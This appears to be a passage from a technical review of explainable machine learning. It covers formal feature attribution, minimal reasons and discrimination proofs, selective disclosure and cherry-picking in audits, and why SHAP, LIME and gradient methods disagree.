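Biradar and colleagues tested the scores on models designed to hide their use of a protected feature. Each model checks whether an input looks like real data, then decides by the protected feature alone if it does and by harmless features if it looks artificial. SHAP and LIME probe a model with altered inputs, many of which look artificial, so their explanations mostly reflect the harmless behaviour.

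The protected feature was race in the Compas data (6,172 defendants) and gender in the German Credit data (1,000 loan applicants). The table shows how often each method ranked the protected feature first, averaged over ten versions of each dataset. Ties count as first place.

| Dataset and target of the deception | The targeted method | Responsibility | Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel |
|---|---|---|---|
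| Compas, LIME | 0% | 91% | 83% |
| Compas, SHAP | 24% | 93% | 84% |
| German Credit, LIME | 0% | 60% | 53% |
| German Credit, SHAP | 2% | 25% | 18% |

The Compas result is strong. SHAP did somewhat better in the main experiment than in the repetitions, but it ranked race first for only 41.6% of defendants, while the three indices did so for at least 86%. The German Credit result is much weaker than the main experiment suggested. The indices ranked gender first in at least 87% of cases in that experiment, but the averages over ten versions were far lower, with standard deviations of 23 to 39 percentage points. On the model built to fool SHAP, the indices ranked the harmless feature first almost as often as gender.

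Ties also account for part of the responsibility index's high score. In the Compas experiments, it ranked each of the two harmless features first for about 60% of defendants too, so an overseer would often have seen race tied for first with features that played no part in the decision.

The indices do well on Compas because the search for minimal reasons uses the model's full logic, including the check for artificial inputs. For most real defendants, an input with only race changed still passes that check, so the decision changes. Race is then in the core, which means it is in every minimal reason and no feature can be in more. An auditor could have caught the deception in these cases with less computation by changing the recorded race and running the model again.

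### How FFA compares with SHAP and LIME on ordinary models

Yu and colleagues compared FFA with SHAP and LIME on models that were not designed to deceive. They trained boosted trees on 11 standard tabular datasets, on topics such as income, credit and heart disease, and listed every minimal reason for each test case. They ranked the features by each method and measured how closely the rankings agreed using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and around 0 for unrelated ones.

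Average agreement with FFA ranged from −0.36 to 0.22 for LIME and from −0.39 to 0.27 for SHAP. Both had their lowest values on the lending data, where their rankings tended to be the reverse of FFA's. In the earlier example, where a boosted tree predicted that a person earns less than $50,000, education is in both minimal reasons and so has an FFA of 100%. Neither SHAP nor LIME ranked education highest, and both gave some weight to the person's family relationship, which is in neither reason.

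Yu and colleagues call the SHAP and LIME scores "quite erroneous", but as they acknowledge in their conclusion, low agreement with FFA proves an error only if FFA is the right standard. The loan example is a reason to doubt that it is. FFA scores all four features equally, while SHAP ranks credit and balance above age and purpose, which fits the fact that either credit or balance alone is enough for the decision.

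FFA also inherits the weaknesses of the strict definition of sufficiency. For one Compas defendant, recorded as African American, both FFA and LIME ranked the feature "Asian", whose value was "no", as the most important. The strict definition allows every combination of values, including records with several race boxes ticked or none, so a feature can appear in many reasons partly because of records that could not occur in the data.

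### Stopping the count early

Counting every explanation is often too slow, so Yu and colleagues also tested how quickly a partial list gives a good estimate. They used boosted trees that classify 10 by 10 pixel images, which are small enough to compute the exact FFA for comparison. The table shows Kendall's tau between each ranking and the exact one.

| Images | LIME | SHAP | FFA after 10 seconds | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
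|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 3 | −0.15 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | −0.33 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Chest X-rays | −0.02 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

On the digits, ten seconds of counting produced a ranking only slightly closer to the exact one than SHAP's, which took less than a second. The estimates improved steadily after that. On images of 28 by 28 pixels, the ranking after an hour had a tau of 0.87 to 0.92, but this was measured against the ranking from the same search after two hours, so part of the agreement comes from comparing the search with itself.

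From a partial count, an auditor can't tell whether a feature that scores zero is irrelevant or the search hasn't yet reached a reason that includes it. In *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution*, Yu and colleagues had to adjust one of their error measures because it became infinite whenever an estimate gave zero to a relevant feature. All these results come from boosted trees, apart from one test on logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features. The exact FFA took less than a second in that test. It is still an open question whether estimates for other models improve as quickly.

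### Different reasons, identical scores

Even exact scores leave out how features combine. Suppose one lender approves applicants who are over 20 and want an education loan, or who have both a good credit score and a high balance. A second lender approves applicants who are over 20 and have a good credit score, or who want an education loan and have a high balance. An applicant who meets all four conditions gets approval from both lenders, for these minimal reasons:

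- first lender: {age, purpose} and {credit, balance}
- second lender: {age, credit} and {purpose, balance}

For both lenders, every feature is in exactly one reason, and every reason has two features. All four features therefore have a Holler-Packel index of 1, and their FFA, Deegan-Packel index and responsibility index are all 1/2. The core is empty and the relevant set contains all four features for both lenders. SHAP doesn't distinguish the lenders either, because it gives every feature 1/4 when measured against a reference applicant who meets none of the conditions.

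Yet the lenders differ on other applicants. A 30-year-old with poor finances who wants an education loan gets it from the first lender but not from the second. An overseer can't tell from any of these summaries whether age and purpose together are enough, but could read the answer directly from the complete reason.

### Showing contrastive reasons, or a few varied reasons

A list of contrastive reasons keeps the information that scores discard. The first lender's approval has four contrastive reasons: {age, credit}, {age, balance}, {purpose, credit} and {purpose, balance}. In the second lender's list, {age, purpose} and {credit, balance} replace {age, credit} and {purpose, balance}. The full list determines every minimal reason, so it is equivalent to the complete reason.

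For a decision tree, the list of contrastive reasons is also quick to produce. Darwiche and Ji tried to list every reason of each kind for 13,963 decisions by decision trees and similar diagrams, allowing 60 seconds for each. The search for minimal reasons ran out of time on 2,222 decisions, and the search for contrastive reasons on only 19, none of them by a decision tree. On a dataset of clothing images, decisions had an average of 105 contrastive reasons and 1,852 minimal ones, counting only the decisions each search finished. But on a dataset of spoken letters the contrastive list was longer, with an average of 18 contrastive reasons and 9 minimal ones.

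Contrastive reasons are also easy to misread. In another of Darwiche and Ji's examples, a college rejects an applicant who has a medium grade average and failed the essay, among other weaknesses. {grades, essay} is a contrastive reason, and the applicant would get in with high grades and a pass in the essay, but not with low grades and a pass in the essay. An overseer who wants to know what was enough for the decision also has to work it out from the list, by finding sets that include at least one feature from every contrastive reason.

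A provider could instead show a few minimal reasons that differ as much as possible. Unlike a score, each reason is a guarantee that the overseer can check, and it shows which features work together. The provider could sensibly aim to include every relevant feature at least once. The loan approval would need all three of its reasons, but the decision with 20 pairs of features would need only two of its more than a million, one with the first feature of every pair and one with the second. The overseer would see all 40 features, but the two reasons would not show that the features can be swapped one pair at a time.

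The overseer needs the relevant set to confirm that the provider has left out no relevant feature. This set is easy to compute for a decision tree but can be very hard to compute for other models. Yu and colleagues note that even for a model written as a list of alternative conditions, like the loan rule, deciding whether a feature appears in at least one minimal reason is $\Sigma_2^P$-hard, which makes it at least as hard as finding a smallest reason for a neural network.

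## What one reason can prove about discrimination, and what selective disclosure hides

One minimal reason for a decision is sometimes enough for an auditor to prove that the model discriminates. Another equally valid reason for the same decision may prove much less.

Suppose a lender accepts anyone with a high income, and also accepts any man with a permanent job. The lender accepts a man who has both. This decision has two minimal reasons, {high income} and {man, permanent job}.

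Darwiche and Hirth call a decision *biased* if changing only protected features, such as sex, can reverse it. They call a model biased if it would make at least one biased decision, even if all its decisions so far have been unbiased. They prove two results that link these definitions to minimal reasons:

- A decision is biased exactly when every one of its minimal reasons contains a protected feature.
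- A model is biased exactly when at least one of its decisions has a minimal reason that contains a protected feature.

### Proving the two results

The result about decisions depends on whether the unprotected features are enough by themselves to determine the decision. If they are, no change to the protected features can reverse it, and removing unneeded features from the unprotected set one at a time leaves a minimal reason with no protected feature. If they are not, some change to the protected features reverses the decision. Every minimal reason then includes a protected feature, because if some unprotected features formed a minimal reason on their own, the full set of unprotected features would also be enough.

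Half of the result about models follows immediately, because a biased decision, like every decision, has at least one minimal reason, and that reason must contain a protected feature.

For the other half, suppose that $R$ is a minimal reason for the decision $f(x)$ and contains a protected feature. The proof constructs two people whom the model treats differently only because of protected features:

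1. Remove the protected features from $R$. Since $R$ is minimal, the features that remain are not enough for the decision. Some input $z$ therefore matches $x$ on those features but receives a different decision.
2. Make a copy of $z$ and give it the values that $x$ has for the protected features in $R$. Call the copy $y$.
3. Since $y$ matches $x$ on all of $R$, it receives the same decision as $x$.
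4. So $y$ and $z$ receive different decisions, although they differ only in protected features.

With {man, permanent job}, step 1 leaves {permanent job}, which is not enough for acceptance because the lender refuses a woman with a permanent job and a low income. She is $z$, and $y$ is a man with the same job and income, whom the lender accepts.

### What each disclosed reason proves

The lender's rule has only eight kinds of applicant, so it is possible to check every decision.

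| Applicant | Decision | Minimal reasons | Biased? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, high income, permanent job | Accept | {high income}; {man, permanent job} | No |
| Man, high income, temporary job | Accept | {high income} | No |
| Woman, high income, permanent job | Accept | {high income} | No |
| Woman, high income, temporary job | Accept | {high income} | No |
| Man, low income, permanent job | Accept | {man, permanent job} | Yes |
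| Man, low income, temporary job | Refuse | {low income, temporary job} | No |
| Woman, low income, permanent job | Refuse | {low income, woman} | Yes |
| Woman, low income, temporary job | Refuse | {low income, woman}; {low income, temporary job} | No |

If the provider shows {high income} for the first applicant, the auditor can conclude that the lender accepts every applicant with a high income, whatever their sex, and so would have accepted him if he were a woman. But the reason proves nothing about how the lender treats people with low incomes.

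If the provider shows {man, permanent job}, the auditor can conclude that the lender refuses some woman with a permanent job whom it would accept if she were a man. The auditor doesn't learn how many such women there are, or that they all have low incomes. The reason also doesn't show whether an applicant gained from being a man. The first applicant didn't, because his income was enough, but the man with a low income and a permanent job did, and the same reason is valid for both decisions.

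Both reasons are valid, so whether the auditor discovers the bias depends on the rule for choosing which one to show. Always showing a smallest reason would hide the bias, just as it would hide the role of age in the loan example.

Every minimal reason for a biased decision contains a protected feature, so a provider who has to give a valid one must name at least one protected feature. Selective disclosure can therefore hide only the evidence found in unbiased decisions, such as those in the first and last rows of the table.

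That evidence can still make a large difference to an audit. Suppose 1% of a model's decisions are biased and 20% have at least one minimal reason that mentions sex. An auditor who reads every minimal reason for ten random decisions has an 89% chance of seeing sex mentioned. If the provider shows only one reason per decision and avoids reasons that mention sex whenever it can, the chance falls to about 10%.

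Darwiche and Hirth give a larger example using the college admissions model from the previous section, where coming from a rich hometown is the protected feature. Luna's admission is biased because all four of its minimal reasons include her hometown. Robin has the same record but is applying for the first time. Robin's admission has five minimal reasons, and two of them leave out the hometown, so the decision is unbiased. The other three include it, which still proves that the model is biased.

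April matches Robin in everything except that she doesn't come from a rich hometown. Neither of the two minimal reasons for her admission includes her hometown. Even an auditor who saw every reason would find no sign of the model's bias, so full disclosure for one decision cannot show that a model is unbiased.

An incomplete list is riskier still. Darwiche and Hirth warn that some methods derive reasons from a set of conditions that fully describes the model but omits redundant conditions. Suppose a lender accepts homeowners with savings, and accepts men who don't own a home. For a male homeowner with savings, such a method may find only {homeowner, savings} and miss {man, savings}, the reason that proves bias. That reason is also minimal, since the lender accepts a man with savings whether or not he owns a home.

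Auditors also need to consider protected features together. In another of Darwiche and Hirth's examples, a college admits applicants who have good grades and who also passed the entrance exam, are male, or come from a rich hometown. Bob has good grades, failed the exam, is male and comes from a rich hometown. His two minimal reasons are {good grades, man} and {good grades, rich hometown}. Both include a protected feature, so his admission is biased. Changing only his sex or only his hometown would not reverse the decision, but changing both would, so an auditor who tested one feature at a time would miss the bias. An auditor who looked for protected features in the core would also miss it, because the only feature in both reasons is his grades.

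An auditor with access to the model can search directly for a pair like $y$ and $z$. PyFair, a program described in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025), does this for neural networks by simultaneously analysing two inputs that differ only in protected features.

### Proxies

Both results apply only to features that someone has labelled as protected. Suppose a lender's model does not use ethnicity but favours applicants from a postcode where most residents belong to one ethnic group. Changing an applicant's recorded ethnicity would never alter a decision, so the model would count as unbiased and no minimal reason would mention ethnicity.

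One remedy is to protect the proxy as well, and Darwiche and Hirth list zip codes among their examples of protected features. Cooper and Bousdira (2026) argue in *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features* that protecting every linked feature would go too far. For example, a person has to be employed to be on maternity leave, but that is no reason to treat employment as a protected feature.

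Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, look for proxies in the reasons themselves. They flag a minimal reason if it doesn't name the protected feature but applies only to real people who share the same value of it. In their example, a small neural network trained on a simplified version of the German Credit data classes an applicant called Yahya as a good risk. The reason given is his age, savings, length of last credit, loan purpose and marital status. It doesn't mention sex, but everyone in the data who was single and wanted a car loan was a man, so the reason applies only to men.

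This example has two weaknesses. Single women do take out car loans, so the link between these features and sex is a quirk of the dataset. Sonna and Grastien's definition of a biased decision also requires all the reasons for it to be biased, openly or through a proxy, but they show only one reason for the decision about Yahya. An auditor would need the other reasons to apply the definition.

Finding a proxy also doesn't prove unfair treatment. Sonna and Grastien find a matching reason that leads to the same decision for women, with the same age, savings and credit length but a different marital status. They therefore conclude that the model treated Yahya fairly.

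Lawyers disagree about what makes a feature a proxy. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) describes the view of Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz, who reserve "proxy discrimination" for features that are predictive because of their link to a protected characteristic. If the link is a coincidence, they treat the case as a more general form of indirect discrimination. A minimal reason that contains a postcode cannot establish whether the postcode is a proxy in this sense, because it doesn't show why the postcode predicts repayment.

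### Combinations that cannot occur

The proof about models constructs $y$ by changing protected features, but $y$ may not describe a person who could exist. Cooper and Bousdira show what can go wrong when some combinations of features are impossible.

In one of their examples, an adoption agency records whether a child is the same race as the first parent, whether the child is the same race as the second, and whether the parents are the same race as each other. Only the last is protected, because using it could discriminate against mixed-race couples. The agency approves an adoption if the child is the same race as both parents.

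Suppose the child is the same race as the first parent but not the second. The refusal then has two minimal reasons among possible cases: the child and the second parent are of different races, or the two parents are of different races. The agency could truthfully show either. The second reason contains a protected feature, but no two possible cases that differ only in that feature receive different decisions, because the parents cannot match each other if the child matches exactly one of them. So the model is unbiased by Darwiche and Hirth's definition, although it refuses every mixed-race couple.

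Ignoring impossible combinations can also cause a false alarm. Suppose a training course is open to people who are neither employed nor on maternity leave. If the check treats it as possible to be unemployed and on maternity leave, the only minimal reason for accepting someone is that they are not employed and not on leave, which includes maternity leave, a protected feature. But nobody can be on maternity leave without a job, so being unemployed is a sufficient reason by itself, and it includes no protected feature. Cooper and Bousdira show that such false alarms can occur even if the constraints link only protected features to each other, or only unprotected ones.

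Cooper and Bousdira prove that these difficulties disappear if no constraint links protected features to unprotected ones. Three definitions of a fair model then agree: no minimal reason contains a protected feature, every decision has at least one minimal reason without protected features, and changing protected features never alters a decision. For cases where such constraints exist, Cooper and Bousdira propose judging decisions by their minimal reasons, after discarding any reason that covers only some of the cases another reason covers. They concede that this is hard to compute in practice.

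### Reasons that hold only near the applicant

Most tools for neural networks guarantee a reason only within a range around the input. A protected feature in such a reason still proves bias. In the proof, $y$ is at least as close to $x$ as $z$ is, because it takes some of its values from $x$ and the rest from $z$. If the range limits how far each feature can move, or how far all features can move in total, then it contains $y$ whenever it contains $z$. So $y$ and $z$, the two people the model treats differently, are both close to the applicant.

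A reason without protected features proves less than it would under the strict definition. Suppose age is protected and can vary by up to five years either way. If a reason for refusing a 50-year-old leaves out age, the lender would also have refused the same person at any age from 45 to 55, but might have accepted them at 30.

A narrow range can also remove evidence. In the loan example, the reason {man, permanent job} disappears if the provider lets income vary so little that it always stays high.

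### Cooperative and adversarial settings

How much these gaps matter depends on what the provider wants. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, where the provider and the recipient share a goal, from adversarial ones, where their interests conflict. Developers debugging their own model are in a cooperative setting, as is a company building a diagnostic tool with the doctors who will use it. A bank that refuses a loan is in an adversarial one. The applicant may use the explanation to challenge the decision, so the bank has an incentive to give one that is hard to contest.

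Bordt and colleagues also consider whether the person giving the explanation and the person receiving it will deal with each other again. Someone who repeatedly explains decisions to the same people loses their trust if the explanations turn out to be wrong. An applicant who receives a single explanation usually can't put this pressure on the bank.

They conclude that methods such as SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations are unsuitable for adversarial settings, mainly because a complicated model generally has no single "true internal reason" for a decision, which leaves the provider room to choose an explanation. They add that an examiner who can test explanations would often do better to test the decisions directly. If society will not allow providers any discretion, the only solution they see is to ban black-box models in favour of simpler ones.

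Minimal reasons answer part of this criticism, because an auditor with the model can check that each one is true, but the provider still chooses which to show. The point about testing decisions directly is also strong for a single decision, since an auditor can change the applicant's recorded sex and run the model again. For the man with a high income, that change does not alter the decision, but the reason {man, permanent job} proves that the model is biased in other cases.

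Researchers use the term *fairwashing* for explanations that make a model look fairer than it is. The bail study by Lakkaraju and Bastani showed that such explanations can strongly affect trust. Even a true reason can fairwash a model, such as {high income} for accepting the first applicant.

### Cherry-picking against a stated ranking

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, asked how well an outside auditor can detect selective disclosure. In their fictional example, Bob refuses Alice a loan and tells her that she would have got it with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. He doesn't tell her that she would also have got it if she had been a man. Bob has said he prefers explanations that change fewer features, so by his own standard he should have given her the one about gender.

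Their definition compares an explanation with the provider's own rules. The provider specifies the models, the explanation methods and a ranking of explanations, including a rule for breaking ties. An explanation is *cherry-picked* if it is not the top-ranked one for that case. This lets an auditor judge the choice without deciding which explanation is best in general. But the definition assumes that the ranking is sound and the provider fixed it before seeing the results. A provider who promises the smallest minimal reason and shows {high income} has not cherry-picked, even though the auditor never learns about {man, permanent job}.

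Hinns and colleagues consider three levels of access:

- With *full procedural access*, the auditor has the stated models, code, random seeds and ranking, and can rerun the whole procedure.
- With *partial procedural access*, something is missing. For example, the model may be private or the seeds unknown.
- With *explanation-only access*, the auditor has just the explanations, as when several applicants compare the ones they received.

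### What the auditor could detect

The simulated audit for the full-access case used a random forest and the Adult dataset of US census records. For each person, the provider produced ten candidate counterfactuals with DiCE, a program that swaps in values from other people's records, changing more features at a time until the decision changes. The provider secretly preferred explanations that left sex, relationship and marital status unchanged.

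When the stated ranking was closeness to the original input, the auditor could see that some explanations were not the best available. When the ranking was based on how many features changed, the auditor found no discrepancy in the first 10 cases, but a better-ranked explanation existed in 8 of the first 100.

The main reason is that many counterfactuals change the same number of features, and an auditor can't object to one that ties for the best score. The number of cases the auditor samples also matters. If 8% of cases contained a discrepancy, a random sample of 10 would miss them all 43% of the time, and the auditor would need to sample 36 for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

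An auditor with partial access might look for signs of selection in the overall quality of the explanations. Hinns and colleagues tested this by comparing unrestricted runs of DiCE with runs that could not change sensitive features. They varied the model's random seed 50 times and the explanation method's random seed 50 times, which gave 100 matched pairs. They averaged each run over the same 500 people. In 25 of the pairs, the restricted run changed fewer features on average, so its explanations were better by this measure.

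This happens because DiCE stops at the first counterfactual that works, and restricting its search can steer it away from unnecessary changes. The restricted runs did no better in the other 75 pairs, so there may be a difference on average. But an auditor who has only one run from a pair can't tell whether its score reflects the restriction or the random seed. The choice of DiCE version affected the results even more than the seed did.

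Detection is almost impossible from the explanations alone. If the auditor knows nothing about the model or the method, any explanation could be the best one available. Hinns and colleagues describe one exception, where the explanations contradict what the provider says about the model. Suppose the provider claims to use a linear model, which adds up weighted features. If some explanations show that a higher income helps one gender and others show that it hurts the other, no linear model could have produced them all.

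### Why reproducing an explanation is not enough

An auditor who reruns the stated procedure and gets the same explanation has shown that the procedure can produce it. The provider may still have tried other seeds, settings, methods or rankings without reporting them. Hinns and colleagues call this "omittance". A rerun can't reveal it, because the auditor can repeat only what the provider disclosed.

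An auditor can prove cherry-picking by finding one explanation that ranks higher than the disclosed one, but to rule it out, the auditor has to know that none of the candidates ranks higher.

Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the provider's choices in advance over trying to detect abuse afterwards:

- Developers of explanation software should let users control every random seed, and should keep other sources of randomness to a minimum.
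- Providers should disclose the full procedure, including all settings and how much computation they used. They should state this as a number of steps where possible, since a time limit gives different results on different hardware.
- Auditors should rerun the stated procedure and test how much the results change with other seeds and settings, while remembering that a match does not rule out omittance.
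- Regulators should work towards standard procedures for each field, such as banking.

If randomness is unavoidable, they suggest that providers commit to a set of seeds beforehand or combine the results from several.

### What carries over to minimal reasons

The definition of cherry-picking applies here unchanged, because it requires only a set of candidates and a ranking. The argument about reproduction also applies. Rerunning the search in the same deletion order gives {high income} every time, so reproducing that result doesn't show whether the provider also found {man, permanent job}.

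The problem with explanation-only access also applies here. Any minimal reason could be the only one, because the model might make this decision for everyone who matches it and a different decision for everyone else. An overseer who sees only one reason therefore can't prove that the provider withheld another.

Minimal reasons are easier to audit than counterfactuals in one respect. The counterfactuals that DiCE finds depend on its seeds and settings, but the model, the features and the allowed range fully determine the set of minimal reasons. For a small model, an auditor can list them all and check the provider's choice against the stated ranking. Ties are still a problem, as in the majority neuron example.

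Minimal reasons also protect Alice better than counterfactuals do. Changing her gender alone would have reversed the refusal, so every minimal reason for it includes gender. If Bob had been required to give her a valid minimal reason, he would have had to mention gender.

The experimental rates of 8 in 100 and 25 in 100 do not carry over to minimal reasons. Darwiche and Ji show that when every feature has only two values, the counterfactuals with the fewest changes correspond one-to-one with the shortest contrastive reasons. Results about such counterfactuals may therefore apply to contrastive reasons, but minimal reasons are a different kind of explanation. The rates also depend on DiCE's random search and on one dataset. Hinns and colleagues did not test minimal reasons, so their study does not show how many cases an auditor would need to check to detect selective disclosure of them.

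## When analysts' methods disagree about the same model

Two minimal reasons for a decision can both be correct even if they share no features. But most analysts instead use attribution scores such as SHAP and LIME, or search inside a network for a circuit, and neither approach normally comes with a proof. When two of these analyses conflict, one may be wrong, or they may measure different things.

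### How often attribution methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues named this problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). They interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often found that the methods disagreed. One had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against the same refusal in another.

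Almost all of them regarded the raw scores from different methods as not comparable. They cared about which features came top, in what order, and whether each feature counted for or against the decision. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures of agreement. Suppose two methods score an approved loan application as follows, with positive scores favouring approval:

| Rank | Method A | Method B |
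|---|---|---|
| 1 | credit +0.40 | credit +0.35 |
| 2 | balance +0.25 | balance −0.30 |
| 3 | age +0.15 | purpose +0.20 |
| 4 | purpose +0.10 | income +0.10 |
| 5 | income +0.05 | age +0.05 |

Four of the measures look only at the top features, here the top four:

- *Feature agreement* is the share of features that both lists include. Credit, balance and purpose qualify, so it is 3/4.
- *Rank agreement* also requires the same position. Only credit and balance qualify, so it is 2/4.
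- *Sign agreement* requires the same direction instead. Only credit and purpose qualify, so it is 2/4.
- *Signed rank agreement* requires both. Only credit qualifies, so it is 1/4.

The other two measures compare how the methods order any chosen set of features. For all five features, the methods order 8 of the 10 pairs the same way, and Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, is 0.7. An analyst could therefore report either 80% or 25% agreement between the same two explanations.

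Krishna and colleagues applied the measures to six methods, four datasets and eight models. Two of the methods were LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that estimates scores by sampling. The other four use *gradients*, which show how quickly the output changes as a feature changes.

For a neural network trained on the Compas data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. Feature agreement looked better, but this measure is lenient here because the researchers compared the top five of only seven features. Any two lists had to share at least three features, and random lists would share 71% on average. On news articles, the researchers compared the top 11 words, and for most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of those words had the same rank in both lists.

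The image results were mixed. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole patches of each image, had a feature agreement of 95%. Two gradient methods that scored individual pixels, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, had a rank correlation of 0.001. The difference in feature size may explain part of this gap, but the two comparisons also involved different methods.

### How practitioners chose between explanations

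In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations for the Compas network to 25 researchers and practitioners and asked which they would rely on. When a disagreement involved KernelSHAP, participants chose it 66.7% of the time. They chose Gradient × Input, which multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, only 7.0% of the time.

In about a third of the stated reasons, participants cited the method's reputation, such as its theory or how recently its paper came out. In another third, they said one explanation matched their intuition better. One participant noticed that Gradient × Input gave weight only to age and race, and thought this might indicate biased data. An auditor should investigate this explanation, just as they should investigate odd-looking minimal reasons.

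Of the 14 participants who had encountered disagreements in their own work, seven resolved them with personal rules, such as using a favourite method, and five had no way to resolve them. Only two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful. The paper's headline figure of 86%, for those who relied on arbitrary rules or did not know what to do, represents 12 of these 14 people.

### Correct scores for different quantities

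Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, trace most of the disagreement to the baseline, the reference point from which a method measures a feature's effect. They illustrate this with data from the formula

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4 + \text{noise}$$

The average values of the four features are 0, 2, 0.5 and 0.4. Suppose a network has learned the formula perfectly, and an analyst wants to explain its output when the features are 1, 2, 1 and 1. The exact scores are:

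| Method | What it measures | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ | $X_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How quickly the output changes with the feature | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Gradient × Input | The gradient times the feature's value | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients from zero | The feature's contribution as all features move from zero to their actual values | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients from the averages | The same, starting from the average values | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
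| Shapley values, which SHAP estimates | The feature's contribution relative to the average output | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

The rankings disagree even though none of the scores contains an error. $X_3$ ranks first by gradient but ties for last by Shapley value. $X_2$ ranks first when Integrated Gradients starts from zero and last when it starts from the averages.

Koenen and Wright also trained networks on simulated data where they knew each feature's true effect. With standard preprocessing, scores from Integrated Gradients and from methods based on Shapley values correlated closely with the true effects across 1,000 test cases. Scores from plain gradients did not, but in another test they almost perfectly separated features that mattered from those that didn't, as long as the effects were linear. The best method therefore depended on what the analyst wanted to know.

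Adding a constant to all of a feature's scores doesn't change their correlation with the true effect, but it can change the feature's rank for a particular person. In the table, moving the baseline from zero to the averages lowers every score for $X_2$ by 2. The simulations had no correlated features or interactions between features, so other causes of disagreement may matter more on real data.

A provider can hide a feature's influence by choosing the baseline. If a lender refuses a woman a loan and the provider compares her with a baseline applicant who is also a woman, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give sex a score of zero, however much the model depends on it.

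### When a disagreement is informative

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists five choices that can make scores differ: the baseline, how a method treats missing features, which altered inputs it tries, what path it follows from the baseline to the input, and how it passes scores back through a network's layers.

How a method fills in missing features matters especially when one feature is a proxy for another. Suppose a model uses postcode but not ethnicity, and each ethnic group in the data lives in a single postcode that it shares with no other group. One version of SHAP fills in missing features independently of the known ones, and it gives ethnicity a score of zero. Another version fills them in with values that fit the known ones. Knowing a person's ethnicity then reveals their postcode, so the two features get equal scores. The zero correctly shows that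 the model doesn't use ethnicity directly, while the equal scores show that ethnicity predicts the decision.

Sarpong and Commey conclude that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods make the same choices. Before reporting a disagreement, they recommend that analysts:

1. check that both methods explain the same output using the same features
2. compare their baselines and their treatment of missing features
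3. estimate each method's sampling error by rerunning it with a larger budget

If everything matches and the scores still differ, the disagreement is substantive. By this standard, we can learn little about the models from much of the disagreement Krishna and colleagues measured, because the six methods compute different quantities.

The principle goes slightly too far, though, because a disagreement between methods can be informative when they measure different things. One of Sarpong and Commey's own examples is the function $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$, with a baseline of zero. The gradient is 0.034, while Integrated Gradients gives 0.993. An analyst who knows what each method measures can infer from the two scores that the feature contributed almost all of the output, but that a small further change would have little effect.

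### What even an exact score can leave open

Agreeing on one method and one baseline would not solve every problem. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, prove that some popular methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. The result applies to methods with two properties, which SHAP and Integrated Gradients both have:

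- *Completeness*: the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline.
- *Linearity*: if the model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

The proof also makes two assumptions. The first is that the possible models are varied enough that behaviour near the input does not determine behaviour further away, which is easily true of neural networks. The second is that the analyst's question concerns behaviour near the input, while the baseline extends beyond that neighbourhood.

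A model with one feature shows why these conditions are enough. Suppose income runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 for the applicant. Under model A, the lender's rating rises steadily from 0 to 1. Under model B, it rises to 1.5 at an income of 0.5 and then falls to 1. Completeness gives income a score of 1 under both models. A slightly higher income would help the applicant under model A but hurt them under model B, and nobody can tell from the score which model the lender uses.

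Suppose an analyst reads the score of 1 and says "more income would help" with probability $p$. The analyst is right with probability $p$ if the lender uses model A and $1-p$ if it uses model B, so a coin weighted to give that answer with probability $p$ would be just as accurate.

This is a worst-case result, so scores may still be informative about the models that people actually train. It would apply just as much if every analyst used SHAP with the same settings, so it does not show that disagreement between methods is unavoidable, although Sarpong and Commey describe it that way. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then querying the model directly, which can work better than many attribution methods. Here, the analyst could raise the applicant's income slightly and see whether the rating goes up.

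### One method that disagrees with itself

Krishna and colleagues used enough samples for their scores to stabilize, but analysts with less computing time can get different answers from the same method. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* gives the example of a credit model that rejects an applicant called Alice. The first run of SHAP ranks her credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest. A second run on the same model instead ranks her savings, checking account and credit history highest.

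The variation comes mainly from how SHAP fills in missing features. It takes values from a sample of other people's records, called the *background*, and a new sample gives slightly different scores. If several features have similar scores, a small change can reorder them.

The researchers ran SHAP five times on each case, with 100 background records per run. For a neural network on two small datasets, German Credit and Diabetes, the feature with the highest average score ranked first in about 96% of runs. On a credit dataset with 45,000 borrowers, it ranked first in only 70.2% of runs, and the top-ranked feature differed between two runs 42.9% of the time. Choosing the background records with a more advanced sampling method reduced that disagreement rate to 32.0%.

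An overseer could easily miss the problem, because almost no pair of runs differed by more than the researchers' threshold for notable disagreement when they measured overall numerical distance. Explanations of confident predictions were not reliably more stable than those of uncertain ones, and on the larger credit dataset they sometimes varied more.

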